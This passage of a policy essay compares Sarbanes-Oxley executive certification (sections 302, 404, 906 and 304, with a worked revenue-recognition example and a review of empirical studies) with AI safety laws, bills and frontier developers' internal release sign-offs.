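The European Union's AI Act requires a named person's signature, but mostly for products other than frontier models. Under Article 47 and Annex V, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must draw up a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, including the name and function of the person who signs it. The declaration also states that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", so the signer acts on the company's behalf and does not take on its liability. The Act covers general-purpose models, which include frontier models, in a separate chapter that requires no such declaration.

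The table includes the final text of SB 1047 for comparison.

| Law or bill | Who signs | What is stated | Who is penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The company complied with the bill's safety duties, and how the officer checked | The company, in most cases only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53, California | No officer | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
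| RAISE Act, New York | No officer; the company names three contacts | Much the same, plus a disclosure of owners and contacts | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for an uncorrected disclosure |
| SB 315, Illinois | No officer, according to summaries | Annual audit | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lead auditor; lead partner of the verification organization | Audit results; the assessment is accurate and complete | The developer, up to $1 million per violation per day; the verification organization can lose its license |
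| FRONTIER Act, revised | No officer signature reported | Results of evaluations | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | No officer signature reported | Case for approval before release | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | No officer signature reported | Findings of government evaluators inside the company | The developer, for its models' unintended actions |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, California | No officer signature reported | Monthly split of computing power, which evaluators verify | Not reported |
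| ASSURE Act, California | No officer signature reported | Findings of outside auditors | Not reported |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A named person, on the provider's behalf | The system conforms to the Act | The provider |

### Who proposes certification now?

Few people currently call outright for officer certification in AI. The clearest proposal is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint. It starts from the premise that AI companies report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for release without "personal liability for misrepresentation".

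SB 1047 was concerned with mass casualties, whereas the preprint cites suicides linked to chatbots, people hospitalized with psychosis associated with AI, and chatbots that fail to recognize a crisis. Its proposal would make companies disclose the humanlike features they design into their products and bar them from escaping blame by treating an AI system as a legal person. Certification would therefore extend to claims about what a product can do and whom it suits. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but many more make such claims. A chief executive could check some of these claims more easily than a forecast of catastrophe, because the product already has users and the company can count complaints.

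The proposal has little standing so far, because it is a preprint, which anyone can post, and none of the bills in the table adopts its plan. Its main contribution is to keep four parts of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act together: certification, audits, an oversight body and internal controls. This matters because a certificate is worth more when someone sets standards for the work behind it. SB 1047 required a signature and an audit, but its final version created no new regulator to receive either. The FRONTIER Act has audits and a regulator but no executive signature.

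The enrolled text of SB 1047 is still the most detailed model for an AI certification. It is weaker as a political precedent because the governor vetoed it and Wiener's successor bill omitted the requirement for an officer's signature. Blazer and Coglianese's plan for aircraft makers has respectable academic backing, but they wrote it for an industry whose regulator already approves each design.

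Better-connected proposals mostly address who should supervise the companies. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues for a self-regulatory organization under federal supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June 2026, and that Google's plan adopted the FINRA structure. FINRA's Rule 3130 requires the chief executive of each member firm to certify every year that the firm has processes for keeping its compliance policies up to date and testing them. An AI version of FINRA could adopt a similar rule without waiting for Congress. This may be the most likely way for certification to reach frontier developers nationally, although an organization that the industry pays for and helps to run might write a weak rule.

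### Sign-offs inside the companies

Senior people at AI companies already approve releases by name or title. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff reported on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. That officer also had to approve relevant training and release decisions, receive reports of noncompliance, and tell the board about any noncompliance that posed a material risk. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in 2024.

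Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year assigned the review of its response plans to councils. It is harder to hold any individual responsible for a council's approval, which is the problem certification is meant to solve.

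These approvals resemble certifications, but they record a decision rather than a statement of fact that could be false. For example, an executive might approve a launch after hearing that the biological tests used an old version of the model. That decision may be reckless, and colleagues may criticize it. If she then signs a statement telling the state that the company ran every test its framework requires, that statement could be false, and she may have committed a crime.

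An internal approval also differs from a filing in who receives it. The approval goes to colleagues and perhaps the board, who can overrule or dismiss the person who gave it but can't prosecute her, and who may want the launch as much as she does. Outsiders usually learn of it only if the company publishes it, an employee leaks it, or a court orders the company to hand it over. A filing goes to an official who has no stake in the release and can compare it with an audit, an incident report or last year's filing.

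State law has nevertheless made the internal approvals more than voluntary. Under the RAISE Act, a company's framework must describe the governance practices that ensure the framework is carried out, and the company can be fined for not following it. If the framework requires a named officer to approve each release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without her approval. But the company can remove that requirement at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

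## What does Sarbanes-Oxley make chief executives and finance chiefs sign?

The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must each sign two certifications with every quarterly and annual report. The first, under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covers the report and the procedures behind it. The second, under section 906, is shorter and carries criminal penalties. Section 404 also requires a yearly report on the company's internal controls, and under section 304 both executives can lose their bonuses.

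### The sworn statements of August 2002

The SEC required personal certification before Congress did. On June 27, 2002, days after WorldCom's admission, the SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* directed the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue to vouch personally, under oath, for their companies' latest reports. The list named 947 companies and shrank slightly as some were acquired.

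Each officer could swear before a notary to a form the SEC had written, which stated that the company's recent reports were materially truthful and complete. Otherwise, the officer had to swear to a statement describing the facts that would make the form incorrect. Either way, the officer had to declare whether he or she had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounting and auditors.

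The SEC did not let officers edit the form. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002), some had added phrases as harmless as "as defined below", and the staff told them to stop. Anyone who changed the substance, or tried to qualify the form in a cover letter, would be listed on the SEC's website under "all other" and would have to explain what was wrong with the reports. SB 1047 left open the possibility that a careful officer would sign only with pages of qualifications. The SEC's order handled this neatly by requiring officers with doubts to spell them out under oath, in public.

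Information Age (2002) reported that lawyers had warned that a false statement could bring criminal charges of perjury as well as civil charges of fraud. A week before the main deadline of August 14, executives at only 87 of 704 companies had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. In the end, reports from 691 companies were due that day, and the officers of 16 filed explanations or altered forms, according to the SEC (2002). The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the procedure had "had the desired effect". But these figures would look much the same whether nearly all the accounts were sound or some officers had signed without checking carefully.

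### Section 302: what the officers state in every report

The SEC's order applied once, to large companies. U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) made certification permanent and extended it to every company that files quarterly or annual reports with the SEC, whatever its size. The SEC's rule took effect on August 29, 2002. Under the current wording, which dates largely from 2003, each officer certifies that:

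- she has reviewed the report;
- based on her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing material that would make it misleading;
- based on her knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects;
- she and the other certifying officer are responsible for the company's controls, designed them or supervised their design, evaluated whether the disclosure controls work, and published their conclusions;
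- they have told the auditors and the audit committee about all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The officers may not change the wording of the certificate or have someone else sign under a power of attorney.

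"Fairly presents" requires more than compliance with accounting rules. The SEC deliberately left out any reference to those rules because it believed Congress wanted a broader standard of accuracy and completeness. A company can apply every rule correctly and still choose accounting policies that hide what happened. An equivalent sentence for AI would have the officer certify both that the company followed its own framework and that its safety report gives a fair picture of the model's risks. That would make it harder to use compliance with a weak framework as a defense.

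The fourth statement covers two kinds of controls. Internal controls over financial reporting are the procedures that keep the accounts right, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Disclosure controls are broader, and are meant to bring everything the company must report, including facts unrelated to accounting, to the people who decide what goes in the report. The SEC coined the term because it believed Congress wanted officers to vouch for non-financial information too. The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore already certifies that the company has a system for informing him or her of AI safety problems, but only those that securities law requires the company to disclose. The system does not have to cover a dangerous test result that investors would not care about.

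*Controls and procedures*, the current text of the SEC's rule in the eCFR, requires the officers to evaluate the disclosure controls every quarter and the financial controls every year. The statements about controls omit the phrase "based on my knowledge" because they describe what the officers did themselves.

Section 302 has no penalty of its own, but the Act treats a violation as a breach of the general securities laws. The SEC can therefore sue an officer for a false certificate, and investors may be able to sue for fraud. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) describes the SEC as uninterested in certificates that are only technically inaccurate.

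### Section 404: grading the controls

Section 404 requires management to include a report on financial controls in the company's annual report. Management must accept responsibility for the controls and assess whether they were effective on the last day of the financial year. The company's outside auditor then gives its own opinion on the controls, alongside its opinion on the accounts.

Congress has exempted smaller companies and "emerging growth companies" (businesses that listed fairly recently and are not yet very large) from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls. Their managers must still make the assessment, and their officers must still sign under section 302, but investors have only the officers' word that the controls work. A newly listed company also gets a grace period before its first assessment, and until then its officers may leave the words about financial controls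 out of their certificates, according to the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*. Registered investment companies are exempt from section 404.

"Effective" would mean little if each company could choose its own yardstick. The SEC therefore requires management to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process, including wide circulation for public comment. Nearly all American companies use the one published by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private group that five accounting and finance associations founded in 1985. COSO first published its framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It has five parts:

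- the control environment, which includes the integrity of senior managers and the independence of the board;
- risk assessment, or working out where the accounts could go wrong;
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication;
- monitoring, or checking that the other parts still work.

COSO sets out principles for each part and leaves the company to design the controls. A factory and a bank can both use it, but neither may write its own framework instead. A frontier developer's safety framework would fail the SEC's test, because the developer writes it alone and does not have to ask anyone to comment. The auditor must also use the same framework as management, so that both judge the controls by the same criteria.

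The grades come from *AS 2201* (2007), an auditing standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the Act created to supervise auditors.

| Grade | What it means | Who must learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working as designed, so staff might not catch a misstatement in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Auditor and audit committee |
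| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past the controls | Auditor, audit committee and the public |

The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether one has happened. "Reasonable possibility" means roughly anything more than remote. No rule sets the size at which a misstatement becomes material, but accountants often start from about 5 percent of pretax profit and then consider whether a smaller error might still matter to investors.

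The PCAOB also lists events that suggest a material weakness, including fraud of any size by senior managers, a restatement to correct a material error, and a material error that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed. If a company has a single material weakness, management may not call the controls effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them, even if the accounts are correct.

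### Section 906: the criminal certificate

Section 906 added a separate crime to the federal criminal code, as section 1350 of Title 18. It requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the securities laws and that it fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The certificate does not mention controls. Both executives may sign the same copy.

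Congress put the knowledge standard in the penalties rather than in the certificate, which omits the phrase "based on my knowledge". Under *Public Law 107-204* (U.S. Congress, 2002), an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. An officer who "willfully" certifies it with the same knowledge faces a fine of up to $5 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. SB 1047's perjury clause would have carried a maximum of four years in prison.

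Section 906 does not define "willfully", and the difference between the two offenses is unclear. In criminal law the word usually means that people knew they were doing something unlawful. Under that meaning, an officer who knew that a report was false, but not that signing it was illegal, might face only the lower maximum penalty, though few finance chiefs could plausibly claim not to have known. Neither offense covers carelessness, as Biden had assured the Senate.

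The section is titled "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports" in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, but it penalizes only people who do certify. An officer who refuses to sign leaves the company with an incomplete filing and probably loses her job, but does not commit this crime. That seems right, since a law that jailed officers for refusing would push them to sign reports they doubted.

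### Section 304: giving back the bonus

Under Section 304, if misconduct leads a company to break financial reporting rules in a material way and it has to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay some of their earnings to the company, regardless of what they signed or knew. They must return any bonus or other incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts, and any profit they made from selling its shares in those months.

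The text requires misconduct, but not the officer's participation in it. A chief executive could lose a year's bonus over a fraud in a distant division that he or she knew nothing about. That gives even executives who could plead ignorance a financial reason to want bad news early. In 2023 the stock exchanges, on the SEC's instructions, adopted broader rules that require companies to recover excess incentive pay from all executive officers after a restatement, even without misconduct.

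### What happens before the signature

When the SEC adopted its certification rule in 2002, it estimated that certifying a foreign company's annual report would add five hours of work for "reading and thinking critically" about the report. That may be a fair estimate of the officer's own reading time, but the procedures that let her sign with any confidence take far longer and involve many more people.

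Much of that work is testing. Over the year, staff or internal auditors identify the accounts most likely to contain a serious error, find the control that should catch it, and test that control on a sample of transactions. They check whether the control is well designed and whether people follow it. They can skip business units too small to cause a material error. The outside auditor runs its own tests, and the PCAOB does not let it conclude that a control works just because it found no errors in the accounts. That rule would suit AI well, since a year without an incident proves little about a company's safeguards.

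Management may not base its assessment on the auditor's tests. It must confirm this in a letter to the auditor, which must also state that management has disclosed every deficiency it found and describe any fraud of certain kinds. If management refuses to provide the letter, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. A company's leaders therefore make private written statements to the auditor in addition to the two public certificates.

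The SEC recommends that companies use a disclosure committee to gather information for their reports, but lets them choose their own method. The committee's members are senior staff who decide what is material and what the company must disclose, and who report to the chief executive and finance chief. The SEC suggests including the chief accountant or controller, a senior lawyer, the head of risk, the head of investor relations and people from the business units. The committee can then hear about a lawsuit from a lawyer and a broken machine from a factory manager, and realize that both belong in the report.

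Much of what the committee discusses comes from sub-certifications, which neither section 302 nor section 906 requires. Typically, a few weeks before the report is due, local managers and accountants answer written questions about whether they recorded every sale in the right quarter, whether they know of any unusual agreement with a customer, and whether anyone has asked them to change an entry. They sign their answers and list any exceptions. The head of the division reviews the responses and signs for the division, and the finance chief's staff collect the results.

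The exceptions matter most, because people may sign without qualification only to tell head office what it wants to hear. Section 806 of the Act gives some protection to employees who record exceptions, since a listed company may not punish them for telling a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Executives also have reason to welcome such reports. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for officers preparing to certify, advises that a good process may help save your job "and even your house".

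### A $12 million error

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has a division that makes factory machines. The company's draft annual accounts show a pretax profit of $120 million. Under the division's contracts, a sale counts only once the customer has installed the machine and signed an acceptance form, and a billing clerk is supposed to check for the form before anyone records the sale.

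In January, the division's controller receives her sub-certification. One line states that the division holds an acceptance form for every sale it recorded in the fourth quarter. She asks for the forms and finds that six are missing. The division recorded those sales, at $2 million per machine, in the last week of December, but the customers had not accepted the machines by year-end. She lists the six sales as an exception and signs the rest. The head of the division, who would have met his annual target with those sales, passes the exception to head office.

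To correct the accounts, the company removes $12 million of revenue and the $7 million cost of building the machines, so its pretax profit falls by $5 million, to $115 million. The error was about 4 percent of profit, a little below the usual starting point for materiality, and nobody outside the company has seen the draft.

The failed control is a bigger problem than the error. The billing clerk left in August and nobody took over the check. The error could have been much larger, because the division has since recorded $90 million of machine sales, which at the same margin account for $37.5 million of profit, almost a third of the year's total. Head office has a second check, but it only flags a division whose quarterly sales are more than $20 million above forecast. An error of $19 million would pass unnoticed and inflate profit by about $8 million, well over 5 percent of the year's total.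 The disclosure committee concludes that there was a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. The missing check is therefore a material weakness, although the actual error was smaller and the company caught it before publication.

The head of the division hires a new clerk in January and asks the committee to treat the matter as closed. The committee can't, because section 404 requires the company to report whether its controls were effective on December 31. The company may describe the repair in its report, but it must still say that the controls were not effective on that date.

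The controller then looks further back and finds that in September the division recorded sales of three machines that customers did not accept until December. The full-year figures are unaffected, but the third-quarter report, published in November, overstated profit by $2.5 million, or 10 percent of the $25 million reported. The company decides to restate that quarter's results.

The chief executive certified that report. Her statement about the accounts was wrong, but she made it "based on my knowledge" and did not know about the machines, so she has not committed a crime under section 906. Whether she keeps her bonus depends on why the division recorded the sales early. If staff misunderstood the contracts, section 304 does not apply. If a sales manager hid the missing forms to meet a target, the restatement may well be the result of misconduct. She would then have to return the $2 million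 bonus due in March, because it falls within 12 months of the November report. The officers would also have to tell the auditor and the audit committee about the sales manager if he had a significant role in the controls.

In February, the finance chief brings her the annual report and both certificates. If the report still contained the $12 million, she could not honestly sign either certificate, even if accountants might consider a 4 percent error immaterial, because she would be knowingly leaving in an error to make the year look better. With the revenue removed, the earlier quarter restated and the weakness disclosed, she can sign both as worded. The section 302 certificate requires her to say that she evaluated the controls, published her conclusion and told the auditor what was wrong, but not that the controls worked.

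She could also press the committee to reclassify the problem as a significant deficiency. The company would then tell the public that its controls were effective, and the auditor might not object. But the classification is a judgment about what could have gone wrong, and the controller's exception, the $90 million and the committee's first conclusion are all on file.

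## Did certification make company accounts more reliable?

Supporters of certification hope that it leads companies to find gaps in their records before the chief executive signs the annual report, which should make company accounts more reliable. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They conclude that financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002, but that the research on why it improved is weak. The research is weakest on certification itself. They write that officers' certifications "seem to have helped as well," but cite no study for this, and they describe the research on investors' reactions to certification as mixed.

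### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Congress imposed certification on nearly every listed company within a few weeks, so researchers had no comparable group of American companies whose officers did not have to sign. Ideally, a random half of all listed companies would have had to certify their accounts, and researchers could have compared them with the other half.

Much else changed at the same time. The PCAOB began inspecting auditors. The Act gave independent directors control over hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. According to Coates and Srinivasan, non-audit work fell from about 51 percent of the fees companies paid their auditors in 2002 to 21 percent in 2005. The stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards of directors. The SEC began to pursue larger companies, with a median market value 13 times that of its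 earlier targets.

Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August 2002, the same week the SEC's certification rule took effect. *The effect of SOX on audit quality* suggests that Andersen's harsh punishment may be one reason audits improved. Investors had also just lost a great deal of money and were reading accounts more suspiciously, which might have made managers more careful even without Sarbanes-Oxley. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) notes that anyone who studies the Act has to separate its effect from everything else that happened around then.

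Comparing American companies with foreign ones can mislead, as research on investment shows. Two groups of researchers compared American companies with British or Canadian ones and found that the Americans invested less after the Act, apparently because executives had become afraid of taking risks. Albuquerque and Zhu then compared American companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 applied. Investment fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the decline had begun by 1999. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the earlier researchers had probably measured an American trend unrelated to the Act.

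Researchers most want to measure fraud, but they can see only part of it because the people who commit it try to conceal it. In 2013, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, assuming that the new auditors of Andersen's former clients would expose whatever Andersen had missed. They estimated that about 15 percent of public companies are engaged in fraud in any given year. When fraud is that common, a rise in discovered errors can reflect better detection. Restatements rose dramatically after the Act, mostly because people were looking harder, and later fell just as fast.

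Fortunately for researchers, the Act's main duties did not all begin together.

| Duty | When it began | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A single sworn statement about recent reports | August 2002, for most | Companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue |
| Certificates with every report (sections 302 and 906) | August 2002 | All companies that file regular reports |
| Management's report on controls and the auditor's opinion on them (section 404) | November 2004 | Larger American companies |
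| The same | About 2006 | Foreign companies listed in the United States |
| Management's report on controls, without the auditor's opinion | Later, after several postponements | The smallest companies |

The sworn statements of August 2002 come closest to showing the effect of the signature alone, because section 404's tests of controls did not begin until two years later. Comparisons around section 404's starting dates show the effect of the controls and the audit, because the officers of every company compared were already certifying their accounts.

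### How investors reacted to the sworn statements

If investors distrusted a company's accounts and the oath reassured them, the company's share price should have risen when its officers swore to the accounts. Researchers test this by calculating an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain. Suppose a share usually moves in step with the market. If it rises 1.5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 0.5 percent.

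Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that, by their count, had to file by August 14. They found no significant abnormal returns around the day the officers certified, and none around August 15 for the few companies whose officers had not certified. These companies were in bankruptcy proceedings or had accounting problems that were already well known. Haslem said in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

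Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a different result for banks in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2005). Hirtle studied 40 of the 44 bank holding companies under the order, leaving out the four whose main business was not banking. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose on average 0.2 to 0.3 percent more than bank shares in general, which was too little to rule out chance. But the banks that certified at least five days before the deadline gained 0.8 to 1 percent, and the first two, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2 percent on July 31.

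Hirtle's explanation is that the first certificates gave investors news about the other banks. Once two banks had certified without trouble, investors could guess that most others would too. Shares of banks that had not yet certified also rose on July 31. She added each bank's gain on that day to its gain on its own certification day and estimated a total effect of 0.85 to 1 percent, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

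She also checked the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gains on the same days. Among the covered banks, the gains were larger at those that outsiders find hard to assess, such as banks with many easily traded assets or banks on which the credit-rating agencies disagreed. One would expect this pattern if the oath resolved some real doubt. Still, 40 banks is a small sample, and much of the estimate depends on a single day, July 31, the day after President Bush signed the Act.

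Other studies of the order also disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified, and not only for banks. Griffin and Lont found that share prices moved more than usual around the certification dates but, in Hirtle's account, not consistently upward. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, argue that investors judge a certificate partly by the background of the chief executive who signs it. Coates and Srinivasan think the methods differ too much to reconcile the results. Most likely, investors learned little from the oath about most companies and something about the ones they understood least. Frontier AI developers are at least as hard for outsiders to assess as banks are, so a certificate from one of them might be more informative than one from a manufacturer.

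However, these studies test whether a signature told investors something new about existing reports, not whether having to sign made officers prepare the next report more carefully. If investors had expected greater care, shares should have risen when the SEC announced the requirement. Hirtle found no significant change in bank shares on May 24, when the SEC's chairman said that an order was coming, or on June 27, when the SEC issued it, though investors may have seen it coming. Investors also knew by July 31 that the smaller banks outside the order would soon have to certify every report under the new Act, but those banks' shares did not gain from the prospect.

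### Accounting adjustments before and after the Act

Researchers usually measure discretionary accruals to find out whether the accounts themselves changed. An accrual is a difference between profit and cash. For example, a company records a sale when it has earned the money, even if the customer pays next year, and it spreads the cost of a machine over the years the machine is used. Most accruals are routine. Discretionary accruals are those that a company's growth and equipment do not explain, and they give managers the most room to inflate profits.

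Suppose a company starts the year with $100 million in assets, reports a profit of $10 million, and takes in $13 million in cash from its operations. Its total accruals are $10 million minus $13 million, or –$3 million. The figure is negative mainly because wear on equipment reduces profit without using any cash. A researcher then looks at other companies in the same industry and year and finds that their accruals tend to rise by 5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue and fall by 8 cents for each dollar of property and equipment. This company has $75 million of property and equipment, and its revenue grew by $20 million, not counting sales for which customers still owe money. Its normal accruals are therefore $1 million minus $6 million, or –$5 million. (The full calculation also has a small term for company size.) The actual figure is $2 million higher, so the company has $2 million of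 discretionary accruals, the adjustments that the model can't explain. They equal 2 percent of its assets and a fifth of its profit.

The researcher leaves unpaid sales out of the growth figure because they are the easiest to invent or to record too early. The six machines in the earlier example would have appeared as discretionary accruals, since the customers had not yet paid for them. But an honest company that made a lot of sales on credit in December would look much the same. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) examined 12 companies with very high figures and found ordinary explanations, such as mergers, fast growth, and write-offs of assets that had lost their value. The measure can show that a large group of companies became more or less aggressive in their accounting, but it can't prove that any one of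 them manipulated its accounts.

*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) compared companies before and after the Act and the SEC's certification rule. Discretionary accruals were lower afterward, and companies recorded their losses sooner. Officers may have become more cautious because they feared prosecution, since prosecutors rarely pursue anyone for making a company look worse than it is. But auditors may also have become more cautious after Andersen collapsed, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Cautious accounts also aren't necessarily more accurate, because they can understate profits.

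Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005. The absolute size of discretionary accruals grew slowly for most of that time. In 2000 and 2001, the years of the major frauds, it was above the long-term trend by 2.7 percent of assets. From 2002 to 2005 it was below the trend by 1.5 percent of assets, mostly because companies made fewer adjustments that raised profits. Since the scandal years were a peak, some decline was likely in any case.

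The researchers then looked at companies with an obvious motive to adjust their figures. Among those that narrowly avoided reporting a loss, discretionary accruals fell from an average of 7.3 percent of assets before the Act to 5.2 percent after it. The average fell from 4.8 percent to 2.9 percent among companies that just matched the previous year's profit, and from 3.2 percent to 2.4 percent among those that beat analysts' forecasts by a cent per share or less. After the Act, these companies still made unusually large adjustments that raised their profits.

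Managers can also reach a profit target by changing what the company does. They can offer discounts in December to bring forward next year's sales, or cut advertising and research. They can make more goods than they sell, which spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units and makes each unit sold look cheaper. Accountants call this real earnings management. In a survey of executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

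Cohen and colleagues concluded that after the Act companies had switched from accounting adjustments to real earnings management, such as offering discounts, overproducing and cutting research spending, possibly because these methods are harder to detect. Production costs rose to 3.2 percent of assets above trend, and spending on research, advertising and administration fell to 1.1 percent of assets below trend. Both changes fit the theory, but cash flow also rose slightly, when discounts and overproduction should both reduce it. These separate measures are a better guide than the researchers' combined index, which adds the three together and so rises when research spending rises, even though cutting that spending is one of the suspected methods.

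Certification would not prevent executives from switching from dubious accounting adjustments to real spending cuts. An executive who cancels a research project to reach a profit target has saved the money, so the accounts are accurate and she can sign them truthfully. But shareholders may be worse off than if she had made a dubious adjustment that reversed itself the following year.

Later researchers have cast doubt on the switch. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate the study, with what they call mixed success. They supported many of its conclusions, but found that both trends depend partly on how the analysis is designed, and that companies tended less to replace one method with the other after the Act. Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and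 long-term post-regulation periods*, disagree more sharply. Using data from 1996 to 2018, and allowing for other influences, they found that companies reduced both kinds of earnings management in the first years after the reforms. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accounting adjustments eventually returned to their old level.

That last result weakens the case that the signature caused the early improvement. Officers signed the same certificates in 2018 as in 2004, under the same criminal penalties, so if the certificates alone had been holding down aggressive accounting, it should have stayed down. Other pressures weakened over those years, as public anger faded and the PCAOB relaxed its rules for auditing controls in 2007. Officers may also have become used to signing. But this is one study, and its result depends on which other influences it allows for. In its simplest comparison,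 which makes no such allowances, both kinds of earnings management declined over the period.

Executive pay also complicates the answer. Cohen and colleagues found that companies tended to have larger discretionary accruals when their executives held more unexercisable stock options, and that growth in such pay could account for the whole rise in accruals in the scandal years. The link weakened after the Act. Coates and Srinivasan cite a similar result by Jiang, Petroni and Wang. From 1993 to 2001, companies made larger accounting adjustments when their chief executives and finance chiefs had more of their wealth tied to the share price. From 2002 to 2006 they did not, and the adjustments were smaller when the finance chief had more wealth tied to the share price.

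This is some of the better evidence for personal liability, because the chief executive and chief financial officer are the ones who must sign. But they could now also lose their bonuses under section 304, and they faced stricter auditors and audit committees, so researchers can't easily tell which of these changes the executives were responding to.

Some companies included a certificate voluntarily before the Act required one. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that those companies were less likely to inflate their profits. But honest executives have less to fear from signing, so they may have been readier to volunteer. A voluntary certificate can therefore help outsiders identify the careful companies. Once everyone must sign, the certificate no longer distinguishes them, so it is useful only if it changes someone's conduct.

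### Companies on either side of the size cut-off

The most convincing causal evidence comes from section 404. When it took effect in 2004, American companies could postpone compliance if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was under $75 million. A company with a float of $74 million was much like one with $76 million, but only the larger one had to report on its controls and pay an auditor to examine them. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies on either side of that threshold.

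Companies that had to comply with section 404 reported significantly lower accruals in 2004, including discretionary accruals, than companies that did not, which Iliev interprets as more conservative accounting. Andersen's collapse, the new exchange rules and the public alarm affected both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Certification can't explain it either, because officers in both groups were certifying their accounts. The difference is due to section 404, though Iliev's comparison doesn't separate the effect of management's testing of the controls from the effect of the auditor's.

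The improvement was expensive. Coates and Srinivasan, citing Iliev, report that compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent. For the average company in the comparison, with a market value of about $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or roughly 0.4 percent of that value in one year. When the SEC extended the deadline for small companies, their shares rose. Investors evidently thought section 404 would cost these companies more than it benefited them, and Iliev concludes that, on balance, it reduced their market value.

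His results cover only small companies in the first year, when the work was new and the auditing rules were at their strictest. Larger companies paid more but could more easily afford it. By one estimate, the 1,000 largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. The cost fell by 15 to 40 percent in the second year, and by roughly another quarter after the PCAOB relaxed its rules in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the audit of their controls, about 30 percent of their total audit fees. Most of the money goes into the work that gives an officer a reason to believe what she signs, and the signature itself costs almost nothing by comparison.

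Foreign companies provide a second test, because their officers had been signing certificates since 2002 but section 404 did not apply to them until about 2006. Arping and Sautner compared European companies listed in the United States with similar companies that were not. As Coates and Srinivasan describe the study, analysts' forecasts for the US-listed companies became more accurate and closer to one another, which suggests that the companies' reports had become more informative. The improvement came after section 404 applied, not while the companies had only the certificates. Of all the studies in the review, this one comes closest to separating the effect of the signature from that of the controls, and its results suggest that the controls mattered more. It can't show that the signature was useless, because section 404 also gave the officers better information to rely on when they signed.

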